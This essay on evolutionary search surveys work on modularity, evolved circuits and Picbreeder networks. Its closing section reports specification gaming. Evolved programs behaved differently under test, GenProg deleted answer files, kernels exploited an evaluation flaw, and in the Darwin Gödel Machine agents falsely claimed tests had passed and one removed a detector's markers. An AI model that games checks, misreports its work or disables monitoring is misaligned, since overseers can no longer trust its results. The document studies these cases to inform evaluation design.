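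Toffoli's objection is stronger for cameras than for intelligence. A schoolteacher can put arithmetic before algebra without knowing how a brain does either, so people can arrange tests of intelligence in order of difficulty without designing an intelligent machine. Candidates can also compete with each other, as in the 1967 poker experiment, and so face gradually more skilled opponents. But an order that suits children may not suit a random program, because children start with brains that evolution has already shaped. School syllabuses don't cover the earlier stage represented by Good's small lizard.

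### Would an evolved system come apart into understandable pieces?

Simon also inferred from the watchmaker argument that if structures with stable sub-assemblies are the ones that have time to evolve, most complex things in nature should consist of parts within parts. Many should also be what he called nearly decomposable, meaning that each part behaves almost independently of the others in the short run and depends only on their aggregate behavior in the long run.

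He illustrated this with a building whose outer walls let no heat through. Its rooms have thick walls, and thin partitions divide each room into cubicles. If the cubicles start at different temperatures, those in the same room soon become equally warm, but temperatures take days to even out between rooms. After the first few hours, one thermometer per room is enough to track the building's temperature.

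Such a system is much easier to understand. A thousand parts form 499,500 pairs that might interact, the same number that made Minsky's patched programs so hard to follow. If the parts belong to 100 groups of ten, there are only 4,500 pairs inside the groups and 4,950 pairs of groups. If Simon is right about evolved machines, this counts against the expectation that their size will make them opaque.

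However, the watchmaker argument is about how a structure forms, and a finished structure need not keep the boundaries between its parts. Once the parts of an organism or program work together, later mutations can connect them in new ways, and selection will keep any connection that improves the score. Even parts that stay separate may not do jobs that a person would recognise. Simon himself suggested that we may see so many hierarchies because complex systems without them escape our observation and understanding. Finding out whether evolved systems have separate parts with recognisable jobs requires evidence from systems that people have taken apart.

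### What it would cost to repeat evolution

Evolution has produced intelligence at least once, in humans. The roboticist Hans Moravec and the philosopher David Chalmers used this to argue that engineers could probably produce it too. Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, examined the argument and estimated how much computing power it would take to repeat the relevant part of evolution.

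Shulman and Bostrom counted neurons, because testing a candidate for intelligence would probably mean simulating its brain. About 10¹⁹ insects are alive at any time. If each has 100,000 neurons, like a fruit fly, that makes 10²⁴ neurons, and including all other animals brings the total to perhaps 10²⁵. Shulman and Bostrom then imagined simulating that many neurons through a billion years of evolution in a computer run lasting one year.

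One estimate ranges from 10³¹ to 10⁴⁴ operations per second, depending on how much detail each simulated neuron needs, although the operations it lists per neuron would put the lower figure nearer 10³⁴. Over a year, or about 3 × 10⁷ seconds, the total would be between 3 × 10³⁸ and 3 × 10⁵¹ operations. The fastest supercomputer of the time performed 10¹⁶ operations per second. If computers kept improving at the recent rate, tenfold every 6.7 years, they would take a century to reach even the bottom of the per-second range.

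Copying evolution directly would be very wasteful, though. Much of natural selection went toward traits like resistance to parasites, and evolution keeps producing mutations that have always been lethal. Engineers could avoid some of this waste and select for intelligence directly. Shulman and Bostrom thought this might reduce the computation needed by 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude, but found no good basis for choosing among these figures. However, their count leaves out the computation needed to simulate bodies and surroundings, which nature already supplied. They expected simple artificial surroundings to be enough, but if evolving intelligence required a physically realistic world, far more computation would be needed.

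### The trouble with arguing from our own existence

All these estimates assume that evolution on Earth was not extraordinarily lucky. If intelligence evolves on only one living planet in 10¹⁰⁰⁰, an extreme case that Shulman and Bostrom consider, then by the 1/p rule, producing it would take about 10¹⁰⁰⁰ repetitions of Earth's evolution.

Anyone who asks how intelligence evolved must live where it did, even if it failed to evolve on nearly every other planet. This observation selection effect complicates the seemingly natural objection that such luck is hard to believe. Philosophers disagree about how to reason when such an effect is present.

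Shulman and Bostrom explain the disagreement with a coin toss. If the coin lands heads, God creates ten people in rooms numbered 1 to 10. If it lands tails, he creates a thousand people in rooms 1 to 1,000. You wake up, find that your room is one of the first ten, and have to judge how likely it is that the coin landed heads.

Under the Self-Sampling Assumption, you reason as if you were chosen at random from the observers who exist. Everyone has a low room number after heads, but only 1 per cent do after tails, so heads has a probability of 100/101. The Self-Indication Assumption adds that your existence is evidence for possibilities with more observers. This gives tails a hundredfold advantage, which the low room number cancels, so heads has a probability of one half.

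The choice greatly affects the argument from evolution. The Self-Indication Assumption favours easy evolution over the extreme case by a factor of about 10¹⁰⁰⁰, because easy evolution would produce so many more observers like us. Almost no biological evidence could outweigh that, which is a good reason to be suspicious of the assumption. Under the Self-Sampling Assumption, if the group is evolved intelligent beings, every member finds that intelligence evolved on its planet in either case, so we can't infer from our existence alone how likely intelligence is to evolve.

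Evidence from other animals is less vulnerable to this problem, because we could have existed even if octopuses had never become clever. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses was a tiny wormlike creature that lived at least 560 million years ago. Octopuses nevertheless developed large nervous systems, good memories and some use of tools, and crows and elephants also evolved intelligence separately. This makes it less likely that those abilities required a freak accident.

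It leaves two gaps. The common ancestor already had nerve cells, which evolved only once on Earth and could have been very lucky. And no other lineage has reached human-level intelligence, so the last stage might be the hard one. Good had supposed the opposite, that getting from a lizard to a baby was mostly a matter of money. Shulman and Bostrom concluded that under the Self-Sampling Assumption the evidence is compatible with intelligence being extremely hard to evolve, though it rules out many particular ways that could be true.

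### The evolution anchor and gradient descent

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, wrote a draft report forecasting when people would build AI able to transform the economy. She estimated that the nervous systems of our evolutionary ancestors had performed about 10⁴¹ operations, and used this "evolution anchor" as one of six estimates of the computation needed to train such a system. It was the largest of the six, and she gave it only a tenth of the weight. The figure is now mainly of historical interest as a forecast, but it is still a useful measure of how much computation copying evolution might take.

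By comparison, the research group Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that xAI had used about 5 × 10²⁶ operations to train its model Grok 4. Cotra's figure is 200 trillion times as large. Developers have probably used more computation since then, but even after a hundredfold increase, Cotra's figure would be two trillion times as large. Today's models cannot do everything that people can, so the two figures are not for the same result. Still, the models can converse, write programs and prove theorems, and developing them did not take computation on the scale of Cotra's estimate for evolution.

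Gradient descent probably explains a large part of the saving, because it finds the slopes for all the connections with about as much computation as a few runs of the network. Measuring them by trial and error would take a trillion extra runs for a trillion connections. With Simon's safe, this would be like learning at once which way to turn every dial and how much each one matters.

We cannot attribute the whole gap to gradient descent, however. The models learn from text written by people, whose brains and culture already contain the results of a very long search, whereas Cotra's figure covers a process that started without any of this. The estimate for a single training run also leaves out the many failed experiments that engineers ran before choosing the networks' layout. So the gap is evidence that gradient descent can substitute for evolution when it has human knowledge to learn from,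 but does not show how well it would do without that knowledge.

Substituting gradient descent also weakens Simon's reason for expecting machines to be made of understandable parts. Hora needed stable sub-assemblies because an interruption would otherwise destroy his work. Gradient descent adjusts all of a complete network's connections together and keeps its progress from one step to the next, so it can improve the whole without first building parts that work on their own. A trained network may still have such parts, but the watchmaker argument gives little reason to expect them.

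## What researchers found when they took evolved systems apart

Simon expected evolved systems to consist largely of nearly independent parts, but the evolved programs of the 1950s and 1960s were too small to test this. By the 1990s, researchers could evolve systems that did something difficult but were still small enough to take apart. Some of these were very hard to explain, while others were surprisingly tidy.

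### Thompson's tone circuit

The best-known example is an electronic circuit that Adrian Thompson evolved at the University of Sussex. He used a reconfigurable chip, a grid of small cells with a memory. The bits in the memory determine what each cell does and how it connects to its neighbours, so a computer can change the circuit by writing new bits. Thompson presented the experiment at a conference in 1996 and described it in *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* (1997).

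The circuit had to distinguish a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone by outputting a steady 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other. This is easy with a clock, because the circuit can count the ticks in each cycle of the tone. Thompson provided no clock and no components outside the chip. A signal passes through a cell in less than 5 billionths of a second, but one cycle of the 1 kHz tone lasts a thousandth of a second, at least 200,000 times as long. Many people thought the task was impossible.

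Thompson let the search use a 10-by-10 corner of the chip's 64-by-64 grid. Each of the 100 cells needed 18 bits, so a candidate was a string of 1,800 bits, which has about 10⁵⁴² possible values. He started with 50 random strings. In each generation, the computer kept the best string unchanged and made 49 new ones, with an average of 2.7 mutations each. It picked their parents mostly from the high scorers.

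The computer tested every candidate on the real chip, not in a simulation. It played five half-second bursts of each tone in random order and added up the output voltage during each burst. If S₁ is the sum of the five readings for the 1 kHz tone and S₁₀ is the sum for the 10 kHz tone, the score was

|k₁S₁ − k₂S₁₀| / 10.

Thompson made the constants k₁ and k₂ slightly different so that a circuit that merely copied its input to its output scored zero. When the constants were equal, such circuits got a small positive score, and the search got stuck on them. His earlier attempts, which checked only whether the output was above or below the voltage that counts as a 1, had failed. A score based on the average voltage could reward a circuit for being slightly better than its parent, which is what Minsky had said hill-climbing needs.

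| Generation | Output of the best circuit |
|---|---|
| Start | Steady 5 volts for both tones |
| 220 | Roughly a copy of the input, with a very fast ripple |
| 650 | Mostly 5 volts for 1 kHz, still a copy of the input for 10 kHz |
| 1,400 | Mostly high for 1 kHz and mostly low for 10 kHz, with strange waveforms |
| 2,800 | Low for 1 kHz and high for 10 kHz, with rapid glitches at 10 kHz |
| 3,500 | Correct except for rare spikes |
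| 4,100 | Correct, with no spikes |

Thompson ran the search for 5,000 generations. Its 250,000 tests, at five seconds each, took about two weeks, and the whole experiment took two to three weeks. He was working on another project meanwhile, so it took almost none of his attention.

Thompson then tried to find out which cells mattered. He ruled out about half of them because no path connected them to the output. Next, a program picked cells at random and fixed each one's output at 0 or 1, leaving it fixed if the circuit still worked as well as before. Some cells' effects were so small that he had to watch an oscilloscope for several minutes to notice them. In the end, 32 cells were enough to do the task.

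A few of those 32 cells had no connected path to the output. Holding most of these at a constant value made the circuit only slightly worse, causing stray pulses or a short delay. But holding one of them constant severely disrupted the circuit, even though its logic output was not connected to anything. Thompson suggested that these cells affected their neighbours through the power-supply wiring or through electromagnetic coupling.

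The circuit also depended on temperature. It worked perfectly over the roughly 10°C range that the chip had experienced during the search. When Thompson put a 60-watt light bulb near the chip and warmed it to 43°C, the output for 10 kHz sometimes dropped to 0 volts. When he opened the laboratory windows on a cool evening and the chip fell to 23.5°C, the output for 1 kHz sometimes rose to 5 volts. This makes sense because a circuit without a clock can only keep time using the physical properties of its components, which change with temperature.

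Thompson tested how much the circuit depended on one piece of silicon by loading the final population into a different region of the same chip. The previously best string lost about 7 per cent of its score, but another came within 0.1 per cent of a perfect score. After 100 more generations, performance was perfect again.

Thompson wanted a circuit unlike anything a person would design. Engineers normally divide a circuit into parts that they can understand separately, restrict how the parts affect one another, and use a clock to synchronize them. Thompson left out these restrictions so that the search could use any behavior of the silicon. The circuit therefore shows how strange an evolved system can be when it isn't required to be understandable, but it is poor evidence about what evolution produces under other conditions.

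### How much of the circuit people could explain

Thompson later examined the circuit much more thoroughly with his colleague Paul Layzell, publishing the results in *Analysis of Unconventional Evolved Electronics* (1999). They wanted to know whether an engineer could rely on such an odd circuit. Some simple systems work normally for a long time and then suddenly change their behaviour, and a search that tests each candidate for five seconds cannot detect such a change.

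They began by treating every cell as an ordinary logic gate and drawing the resulting circuit. It had three parts, which they called A, B and C, and several loops in which a gate's output could travel back to its own input. Digital designers avoid such loops unless a clock controls them.

When the input is high, however, gates in A and B cut all the loops there. An AND gate, for example, can cut a loop because it outputs 0 whenever one of its inputs is 0, regardless of the other input. Within 20 billionths of a second, every gate in A and B settles to a fixed value and keeps it until the input drops. Part C is a loop that holds the output steady.

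Thompson and Layzell also found that the output changes only when the input drops, and that the circuit needs only one pulse to tell the two frequencies apart. Each pulse lasts 500 millionths of a second in a 1 kHz square wave and 50 millionths in a 10 kHz wave. The circuit gives the right output within 200 billionths of a second after the pulse ends, so it must somehow measure the pulse's length. Yet it seemed completely inactive during the pulse, with nothing running that could keep time.

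They found this hard to believe and checked it in several ways. The chip's power consumption fell to its resting level during the pulse. They sent internal signals one at a time to an outside pin and saw no activity. They also built a detector from two spare cells to catch pulses too short to see from outside, and it caught none. Neither a computer simulation of the circuit nor a copy built from separate chips ever did the task.

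They found a useful clue in the search's history. The output of the first circuit in the run to respond to frequency at all oscillated after each pulse, at one of two rates depending on the pulse's length. Its immediate predecessor always oscillated at the slower rate. The two circuits had identical logic diagrams and differed only in details such as where a cell got an input it didn't use, so the new behaviour had to come from something the diagram left out.

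When the pulse ends, part A of the final circuit starts oscillating in a way that depends on the pulse's length. Parts B and C use the first 100 billionths of a second of this oscillation to settle on a steady output. Thompson and Layzell understood B and C well enough to reproduce their behaviour in a simulation. They could also explain the apparently unconnected cells, which were all next to, or part of, the path of the signals from A to B and C. These signals have to arrive at precise times, and changing their delays in the simulation had much the same effect as interfering with the cells.

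The researchers still could not explain how the pulse's length affected the way part A started. They ruled out hidden activity in the circuit and heating of the chip, and guessed that a small unintended store of charge slowly filled or emptied during the pulse. They confirmed that the circuit did worse on another chip of the same type.

Their original question had a fairly reassuring answer, though. Every high half-cycle of the input returns the logic to the same fixed state, so a fault is very unlikely to build up over a long period. They could conclude this without knowing how the circuit kept time, so an incomplete explanation can be enough to answer an important question about safety or reliability.

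Thompson and Layzell could read all 1,800 bits, but they could not explain the part that depended on the chip's stray electrical properties, which those bits do not record. A program running on an ordinary digital computer does not depend on such properties, so anyone who has it can copy it exactly and inspect every number in it. If an evolved program is still hard to understand, it must be for some reason other than unrecorded properties of the hardware.

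Other engineers had similar trouble with evolved electronics. Salon's *When machines breed* (2004) quotes a 2002 paper in which Jon Bird and Layzell wrote that it had "proved difficult to clarify" how their evolved oscillators worked. But the same article mentions that some searches had found designs that inventors had already patented, so evolution does not always produce something foreign to human engineering.

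### Hillis's sorting networks

W. Daniel Hillis evolved a system that he could not explain, even though it involved no hidden physics. In about 1990, he used the Connection Machine, a computer he had designed with tens of thousands of simple processors, to evolve sorting networks. These are fixed lists of compare-and-swap steps, and his had to put any sixteen numbers in order. The shortest such list known at the time had 60 steps, and a person had found it in 1969.

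At first, the search got stuck on lists that sorted most inputs correctly, and its best complete solution had 65 steps. Hillis then let the tests evolve as well. A set of test inputs scored well if the lists failed on it, so whenever a weakness became common among the lists, tests that exposed it also became common. This kept the search from getting stuck on lists with a fault that the tests rarely caught. The search then found a list of 61 steps. Hillis had given it a good start by beginning every list with 32 steps from the best human designs.

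In *The Pattern on the Stone* (1998), Hillis wrote that he had carefully examined the evolved sorting programs and did not understand them. He had no simpler explanation of how they worked than the instructions themselves, and thought there might not be one. Von Neumann had made a similar conjecture about the visual brain fifty years earlier, but the programs Hillis described were short enough to fit on one page.

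Hillis is only one expert, and someone else might succeed where he failed. But he was well qualified and could inspect everything. His case is better evidence than Thompson's circuit that evolved software can be opaque without being large.

Hillis could still be sure that a list worked. The theorem that shows 256 tests are enough for eight numbers also shows that 65,536 are enough for sixteen, and a computer can run them almost instantly.

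### When evolution produces separate parts

Neither Thompson nor Hillis rewarded candidates for being well organised. In *Spontaneous Evolution of Modularity and Network Motifs* (2005), Nadav Kashtan and Uri Alon of the Weizmann Institute in Israel showed that choosing different goals can produce circuits with clearly separate parts.

Kashtan and Alon evolved small simulated circuits with four inputs, X, Y, Z and W, from the same kind of logic gate that Turing had used in his random networks. One goal was to output 1 if X differs from Y *and* Z differs from W. When they kept this goal fixed, the evolved circuits did the task perfectly but had tangled wiring. They then switched between this goal and a second one every 20 generations. The second goal was to output 1 if X differs from Y *or* Z differs from W. The circuits that evolved under the changing goals had one part that compared X with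 Y, another that compared Z with W, and a third that combined the two answers.

The two goals require different outputs for eight of the sixteen possible inputs, those in which exactly one pair contains two different values. A circuit that is perfect for one goal therefore gets only half the answers right when the goal changes. If the circuit has separate parts, a small change to the third part can make it perfect again, because both goals need the same two comparisons. In a tangled circuit, the same repair may require changes in many places at once. Over many switches, the circuits that are quick to repair leave more descendants.

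This worked because the two goals shared subproblems, and goals that changed at random did not have the same effect. So the experimenters had to know how to divide the task before they could choose suitable goals. This is a smaller difficulty than the one Toffoli described for the camera, since they did not have to design any of the parts, but it could be serious for a task that nobody knows how to divide.

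Jeff Clune, Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Hod Lipson described a simpler method in *The Evolutionary Origins of Modularity* (2013). They evolved neural networks to detect whether there was an object on both sides of an eight-pixel image, with four pixels on each side. In some runs they selected networks only for correct answers. In others they also selected for low connection costs, similar to the material and energy an animal needs for its nerves.

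The networks evolved with a connection cost were much more modular, and their answers were no worse. Many of them processed the left and right sides separately before combining the results. The penalty favours separation because connections between unrelated parts add to the total and rarely help. For example, joining every one of eight inputs to every one of eight units takes 64 connections, but joining each group of four inputs to its own four units takes only 32.

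Both experiments support Simon's expectation that evolved systems can be nearly decomposable, but show that this depends on the conditions. Kashtan and Alon's search produced non-modular systems when the goal stayed the same, and Clune's group got far less modular networks when the search did not penalize connections. Both groups also chose tasks that divide neatly into two halves. Even when a system does separate into parts, each part may still be as hard to understand as one of Hillis's lists.

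### Evolved and trained networks that draw the same picture

A fair comparison of evolution with gradient descent would use two networks that do exactly the same thing, one made by each method. Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) made such a comparison in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, using networks from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures.

Each picture on Picbreeder came from its own small neural network. The network took a point's horizontal and vertical coordinates and its distance from the centre, and output the colour at that point. Applying it to every point drew the picture. A visitor to the site saw 15 pictures and chose one or more as parents, and the computer made the next set by mutating and combining their networks. The networks started small and occasionally gained new units and connections. Visitors had no common goal and could change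 their own goals whenever something interesting appeared.

These networks are unusually easy to inspect because each unit inside them also has a value at every point, and those values can be displayed as a picture. For instance, a unit that calculates e^(−x²) from the horizontal coordinate x gives 0.78 at both x = 0.5 and x = −0.5. Its picture is symmetric, and so is the picture of any later unit whose inputs are all symmetric.

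Kumar and colleagues took a network that drew a skull and rearranged it into layers without changing what it calculated. They then took a second network with the same layout, gave it random connection strengths, and used gradient descent to train it to reproduce the skull point by point. The two skulls looked practically identical.

The networks were very different inside. In the evolved network, symmetry appeared in the early layers and lasted through the later ones, and separate units corresponded to the overall shape, the eyes, the nose and the mouth. The trained network's units produced irregular patches that looked little like a skull, and the two sides became symmetric only at the output.

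The researchers also changed one connection strength at a time and redrew the picture. In the evolved network, changing one connection opened and closed the mouth, and changing another made the skull wink. Such changes to the trained network only distorted the picture. Kumar and colleagues call the trained network's organisation "fractured" because it stores a single regularity, such as symmetry, in several unrelated pieces, and "entangled" because features that should be independent interfere with one another.

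The trained network might have a tidy organisation spread across many units, which looking at units one by one would miss. To test this, the researchers looked at combinations of units and changed many connections at once in random directions. Again, only the evolved skull varied in meaningful ways. They found the same contrast with two other Picbreeder pictures, and when they trained networks made of a more standard type of unit.

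The comparison is striking, but it covers only three pictures and very small networks. Picbreeder had produced all three pictures, so a tidy network for drawing each one was known to exist. The two methods also differed in more than how they changed the connections. People made thousands of choices in breeding the evolved networks, and people tend to like symmetry. Among the skull's ancestors, symmetric patterns appeared long before anything like a face did. The networks trained by gradient descent were instead adjusted from the start to match the finished picture.

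An older experiment suggests that this difference in route matters more than the difference between evolution and gradient descent. In *On the Deleterious Effects of A Priori Objectives on Evolution and Representation* (2011), Woolley and Stanley used Picbreeder's own evolutionary algorithm but replaced the human visitors with a fixed target picture. According to Kumar and colleagues, the networks evolved this way had many more units and connections than the originals. An ordinary evolutionary search with a fitness function may therefore produce the same kind of messy network as gradient descent. If so, we cannot expect an evolved thinking machine, the sort Fogel had in mind, to be easier to understand than a trained one.

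### Later work on the Picbreeder networks

Gradient descent can also do better than it did in the original comparison. A separate group, Do, Shah and colleagues (2026), worked with the same pictures in *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime*. When they kept the evolved network's special pattern of wiring but gave the other connections new random strengths, training produced a partly organised network with many symmetric units. They also developed a way to remove units that duplicated others in the same layer, which reduced one network from 5,477 connections to 343 and made it visibly tidier. Other methods of cutting networks to the same size did not make them tidier, and neither did the group's own method when the network had too few or too many layers.

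Do and colleagues measured how organised the networks were by slightly changing each connection and using an AI model to check whether the picture still showed the same object, such as a skull. The measure is rough because a connection that barely affects the picture also passes this test. But it let them compare many networks without relying on their own impressions.

Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026), in *Are UFOs Real?*, repeated the comparison with the Picbreeder butterfly and again found that ordinary gradient descent gave irregular, asymmetric units. They then trained the drawing network together with a second network that tried to compress each unit's pattern, about 65,000 values, into two numbers and reconstruct it. Poor reconstructions counted against the drawing network, so training favoured regular patterns. Successful runs gave much more symmetric units but drew the butterfly's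 body slightly worse. The method did not always work, and the results depended on the random starting connection strengths. Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley, two of the paper's four authors, had also worked on the 2025 study, so this is not an independent replication.

A tidy network may also be easier to change safely. In *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting*, Lehman and Stanley (2026) repeatedly retrained networks on a variation of one part of a picture, then on the original again, and checked whether the rest of the picture changed. The evolved networks forgot substantially less than the trained ones when the new material suited the evolved networks' organisation. For instance, retraining on the pixels of an opening mouth can leave the rest of the face intact.

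Nobody has yet established how much of the tidiness came from human taste. *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (2026) describes a rebuilt Picbreeder in which AI models chose the pictures. The models tended to pick the same few forms repeatedly, often publishing dozens of near-copies. Making some of the choices at random gave more variety but less refined pictures. Sakana AI's *The AI Picbreeder Experiment*, a summary of the same project, describes a skull that evolved under the models' choices. Its network was less fractured than the one trained by gradient descent, but not as cleanly organised as the one people had bred. This fits the idea that evolving without a fixed target helps and that human judgement adds something more, but the evidence is a single skull, and Kumar was also one of the authors.

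## Reports of evolved systems that met the score and missed the purpose

Visitors to Picbreeder could reject a picture for any reason, including one that had not occurred to them until they saw it. A search with a fitness function has no such safeguard. It keeps a candidate that scores high even if the candidate defeats the purpose of the score. Researchers call this specification gaming. Wiener warned of the same problem in 1960, saying that a machine's purpose must be the one we really desire.

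For years, people who worked with evolutionary search shared such examples mainly by word of mouth. Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2018) gathered first-hand accounts of these and other surprises in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*. They asked for stories on the field's mailing lists and chose 32 from 90 submissions. The journal *Artificial Life* published the collection in 2020.

### How a search ends up with the wrong solution

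Suppose one random candidate in a million does what the experimenter wants, and one in ten thousand gets a perfect score some other way. A blind search that stops at the first perfect score will find an unwanted candidate about 99 times out of 100. Most evolutionary searches build on small improvements instead, so their results also depend on which kind of solution they can approach that way. Lehman and colleagues think evolutionary search probably surprises people most often because the score doesn't match the intended goal.

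Opacity can delay the discovery of a mismatch between score and purpose, though it doesn't cause the mismatch. A candidate that scores well without serving its purpose looks like a success to anyone who sees only the score. If the experimenter can't tell how the candidate works, the problem may stay hidden until somebody observes the candidate under different conditions or measures something else.

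### Sims's falling creatures

In 1994, Karl Sims evolved virtual creatures in a simulated world with gravity and friction. Their bodies were made of connected blocks, and small neural networks controlled their joints. To evolve walking, he scored each creature by its average speed over the ground during ten simulated seconds. He hoped for limbs or snake-like movements. Instead, the creatures became tall and rigid and fell over, and some added a somersault to get further.

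A rough calculation shows why falling was so easy to evolve. If a uniform tower tips over about its foot and then lies still, its centre moves sideways by half its height. Over ten seconds, a tower 10 metres tall averages 0.5 metres per second, and one 11 metres tall averages 0.55. Each small increase in height improves the score, so hill-climbing can reach taller towers step by step. Walking is harder to evolve because several joints must move in a suitable order before the creature gets anywhere.

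Anyone who watched the simulation could see the problem. Sims fixed it by letting each creature fall and settle before he measured its speed.

Peter Krcah tried to evolve creatures that could jump. He first rewarded the greatest height that a creature's centre of gravity reached, and sometimes got tall towers that did not move. He then rewarded the height reached by whichever block had started lowest. Some very tall creatures now scored nearly ten times as well as before and, judged by score alone, looked like excellent jumpers. When Krcah watched them, he saw a creature with a heavy head on a long pole. It kicked its foot off the ground and toppled head first, which swung the foot high into the air.

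### The oscillator that picked up a radio signal

Paul Layzell, who had helped Thompson analyse the tone circuit, tried to evolve an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal of its own. He used ten transistors and no capacitors, and wanted a frequency of 25,000 cycles per second. Bird and Layzell, in *The Evolved Radio and its Implications*, the 2002 paper that *Salon* quoted, give the score for any output above 60 cycles per second as

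a + k × (f_min / f_max) × (f_target − |f_target − f|).

Here a is the strength of the output, f is its average frequency, f_min and f_max are the lowest and highest of 20 frequency readings, and k is a constant. Below 60 cycles per second, the score is just a. A perfectly steady signal at 20,000 cycles per second earns 80 per cent of the maximum for the second term, whatever its source.

Layzell included the term *a* in the score to reward any output, even noise. Transistors connected at random are very unlikely to oscillate, and his preliminary searches, which rewarded only oscillation, had failed to get started. Adding *a* got the search started, but it also rewarded circuits that amplified a signal from elsewhere.

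Some of these amplifiers apparently picked up radio signals from nearby computers, using the circuit board's metal tracks as an aerial. The equipment took its 20 readings over two thousandths of a second, about 50 cycles at the target frequency, and the radio signals stayed steady long enough to score well. The researchers discovered the problem when an oscilloscope showed that the circuits' signals were weak and fluctuated rapidly in frequency.

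Ten of the 20 runs produced real oscillators within 1 per cent of the target frequency. Their workings proved hard to explain, so this difficulty was no sign that a circuit was a fake. Some of these oscillators stopped working when someone unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby workbench, a fault that a test with the iron plugged in could not reveal.

### Ofria's organisms and the test environment

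Charles Ofria of Michigan State University wanted to study how self-copying computer programs evolve to cope with a high mutation rate. These digital organisms could also copy themselves faster by performing certain tasks, and he wanted to exclude that advantage. Whenever a mutation occurred, his system paused and measured the mutant's copying rate in a separate test environment. If the mutant copied itself faster than its parent, the system deleted it.

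Ofria expected copying rates to stop improving, and at first they did. Later they began to rise again, although he was still testing every mutant. He eventually realised that the test environment always gave the organisms the same inputs. They had evolved to stop copying themselves when they received those inputs, so the test did not detect how fast they copied themselves elsewhere.

This did not require any organism to understand that it was in a test. The system deleted mutants that were faster in both the main environment and the test, and kept those that happened to be faster only in the main environment. The filter therefore selected for mutants that behaved differently in the two environments, contrary to what Ofria wanted.

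Ofria next drew the test inputs from the same random distribution as the real ones. Copying rates still rose, because organisms evolved that performed the useful tasks only some of the time. Suppose an organism faces one test and then has one chance to benefit from a task, and it performs the task with probability q each time. It passes the test if it doesn't perform the task, so it both passes and later benefits with probability q(1 − q). This probability is highest, at one in four, when q is one half. Ofria finally solved the problem by tracking copying rates along each line of descent and removing any organism that would have copied itself faster than its ancestors.

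### Repairs that only satisfied the tests

GenProg uses evolutionary search to repair faulty software. A user supplies tests, and the fitness function counts how many each altered version passes. When MIT Lincoln Laboratory tried GenProg on a faulty sorting program, the tests checked whether the output was in order. GenProg produced a version that always returned an empty list, which passed because it contained no numbers in the wrong order.

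The people who wrote the tests left out the requirement that the output contain the same numbers as the input, which a human programmer would have taken for granted. Running the altered program on a few numbers exposes the fault, because the program returns nothing.

In another experiment, GenProg had to make a program's output match correct answers stored in files. After several generations, many candidates suddenly got perfect scores. This gave the researchers a reason to read the programs, and because the code was readable, they could see that the programs were still broken. One candidate had deleted the answer files, and with the files missing, the scoring program gave full marks to every candidate, whether or not it worked.

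### Searches that use language models

In some recent evolutionary searches, a language model writes the new candidates. The changes are no longer random, because the model was trained on a great deal of human code. But selection still depends on a score, so a candidate can score well and miss the purpose.

In February 2025, Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, a system that evolved kernels, which are small programs that run calculations on graphics processors. The company wanted kernels that gave the same answers as existing software in less time, and reported speed-ups of 10 to 100 times. According to Import AI (2025), a newsletter on AI research, a Twitter user examined some of the kernels and found that some results were bogus. Sakana AI then acknowledged that the system had exploited a memory flaw in the evaluation code, which sometimes let it avoid the correctness check. *Sakana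 AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025) quotes the company's statement that such searches can "find ways to trick the verification sandbox".

*Kevin* (2025), a paper on training a model to write kernels, describes such a flaw in KernelBench, a widely used set of kernel-writing problems. The evaluation program ran a correct reference version first, and the kernel being tested could then receive the same memory for its output. That memory still held the right answer, so a kernel that calculated only part of it could pass. The researchers fixed the flaw by running the tested kernel before the reference version.

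*Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (2025), a follow-up to Sakana AI's work, describes kernels that passed KernelBench's checks with false speed-ups of 50 to 120 times, and proposes a stricter benchmark. *SOL-ExecBench* (2026) reports that AI agents still cheated on timing, for instance by delaying the calculation until timing had finished. Its evaluation program now checks that the whole output exists and that nobody has tampered with important functions.

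In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) evolved coding agents, which are programs that use a language model to edit software. Older agents produced new ones by rewriting their own code. The computer scored the new agents on programming problems, archived those that could still edit code, and chose the next parents from the archive. After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50 per cent of the problems in one set, compared with 20 per cent for the original.

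When its input was very long, the language model inside the agents sometimes wrote that it had run tests and that they had all passed, although it had run none. Evolution did not cause this fault, but Zhang and colleagues set up another evolutionary search to fix it. Their software placed a marker in the record whenever an agent really used a tool. If such markers appeared in the model's own text, a detector flagged the text as an imitated result.

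Agents could score up to 2 points for avoiding invented results and using real tools. During 150 rounds, one agent reached 1.67 by actually inventing fewer results. Another, with only two modifications in its ancestry, scored a perfect 2, but it had removed the markers that the detector used to recognise invented test results. The model could still invent them without being detected.

The agents had instructions not to change the markers, but the score did not enforce this rule. An instruction may influence what a language model writes, but once a new agent exists, selection depends on the score. Zhang and colleagues had hidden the detector's code from the agents, and they found that gaming was more frequent when the agents could see it. They could trace the false success to a short change in the agent's code because the archive recorded every modification. The archive also still held the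 agent that had scored 1.67, which a search that kept only the top scorer would have discarded.

### What the reports leave unknown

One well-documented case is enough to prove that specification gaming happens and show how it came about. To estimate how often it happens, we also need to know how many searches were run, no matter how many cases we collect. If the 90 stories sent to Lehman and colleagues came from 200 searches, 45 per cent of those searches produced a surprise of some kind. If they came from 100,000 searches, fewer than 0.1 per cent did.

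The stories are also a biased sample. People remember and submit the surprising ones, and Lehman and colleagues picked a "greatest hits" collection from these. Other failures never become public because scientific papers usually describe only the final successful experiment. People also can't submit cases they haven't noticed, so the collection is least informative about gaming in systems that are hard to inspect.

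A surprising solution can also be correct. Babak Hodjat's evolutionary system once solved a logic problem with what seemed to be too few rules. He and his colleagues suspected a fault in the scoring and tested every possible case, but the solution was right each time. It needed fewer rules because it used the order in which the system applied them. When it is impossible to test every case, it may be much harder to tell an ingenious solution from one that merely scores well.

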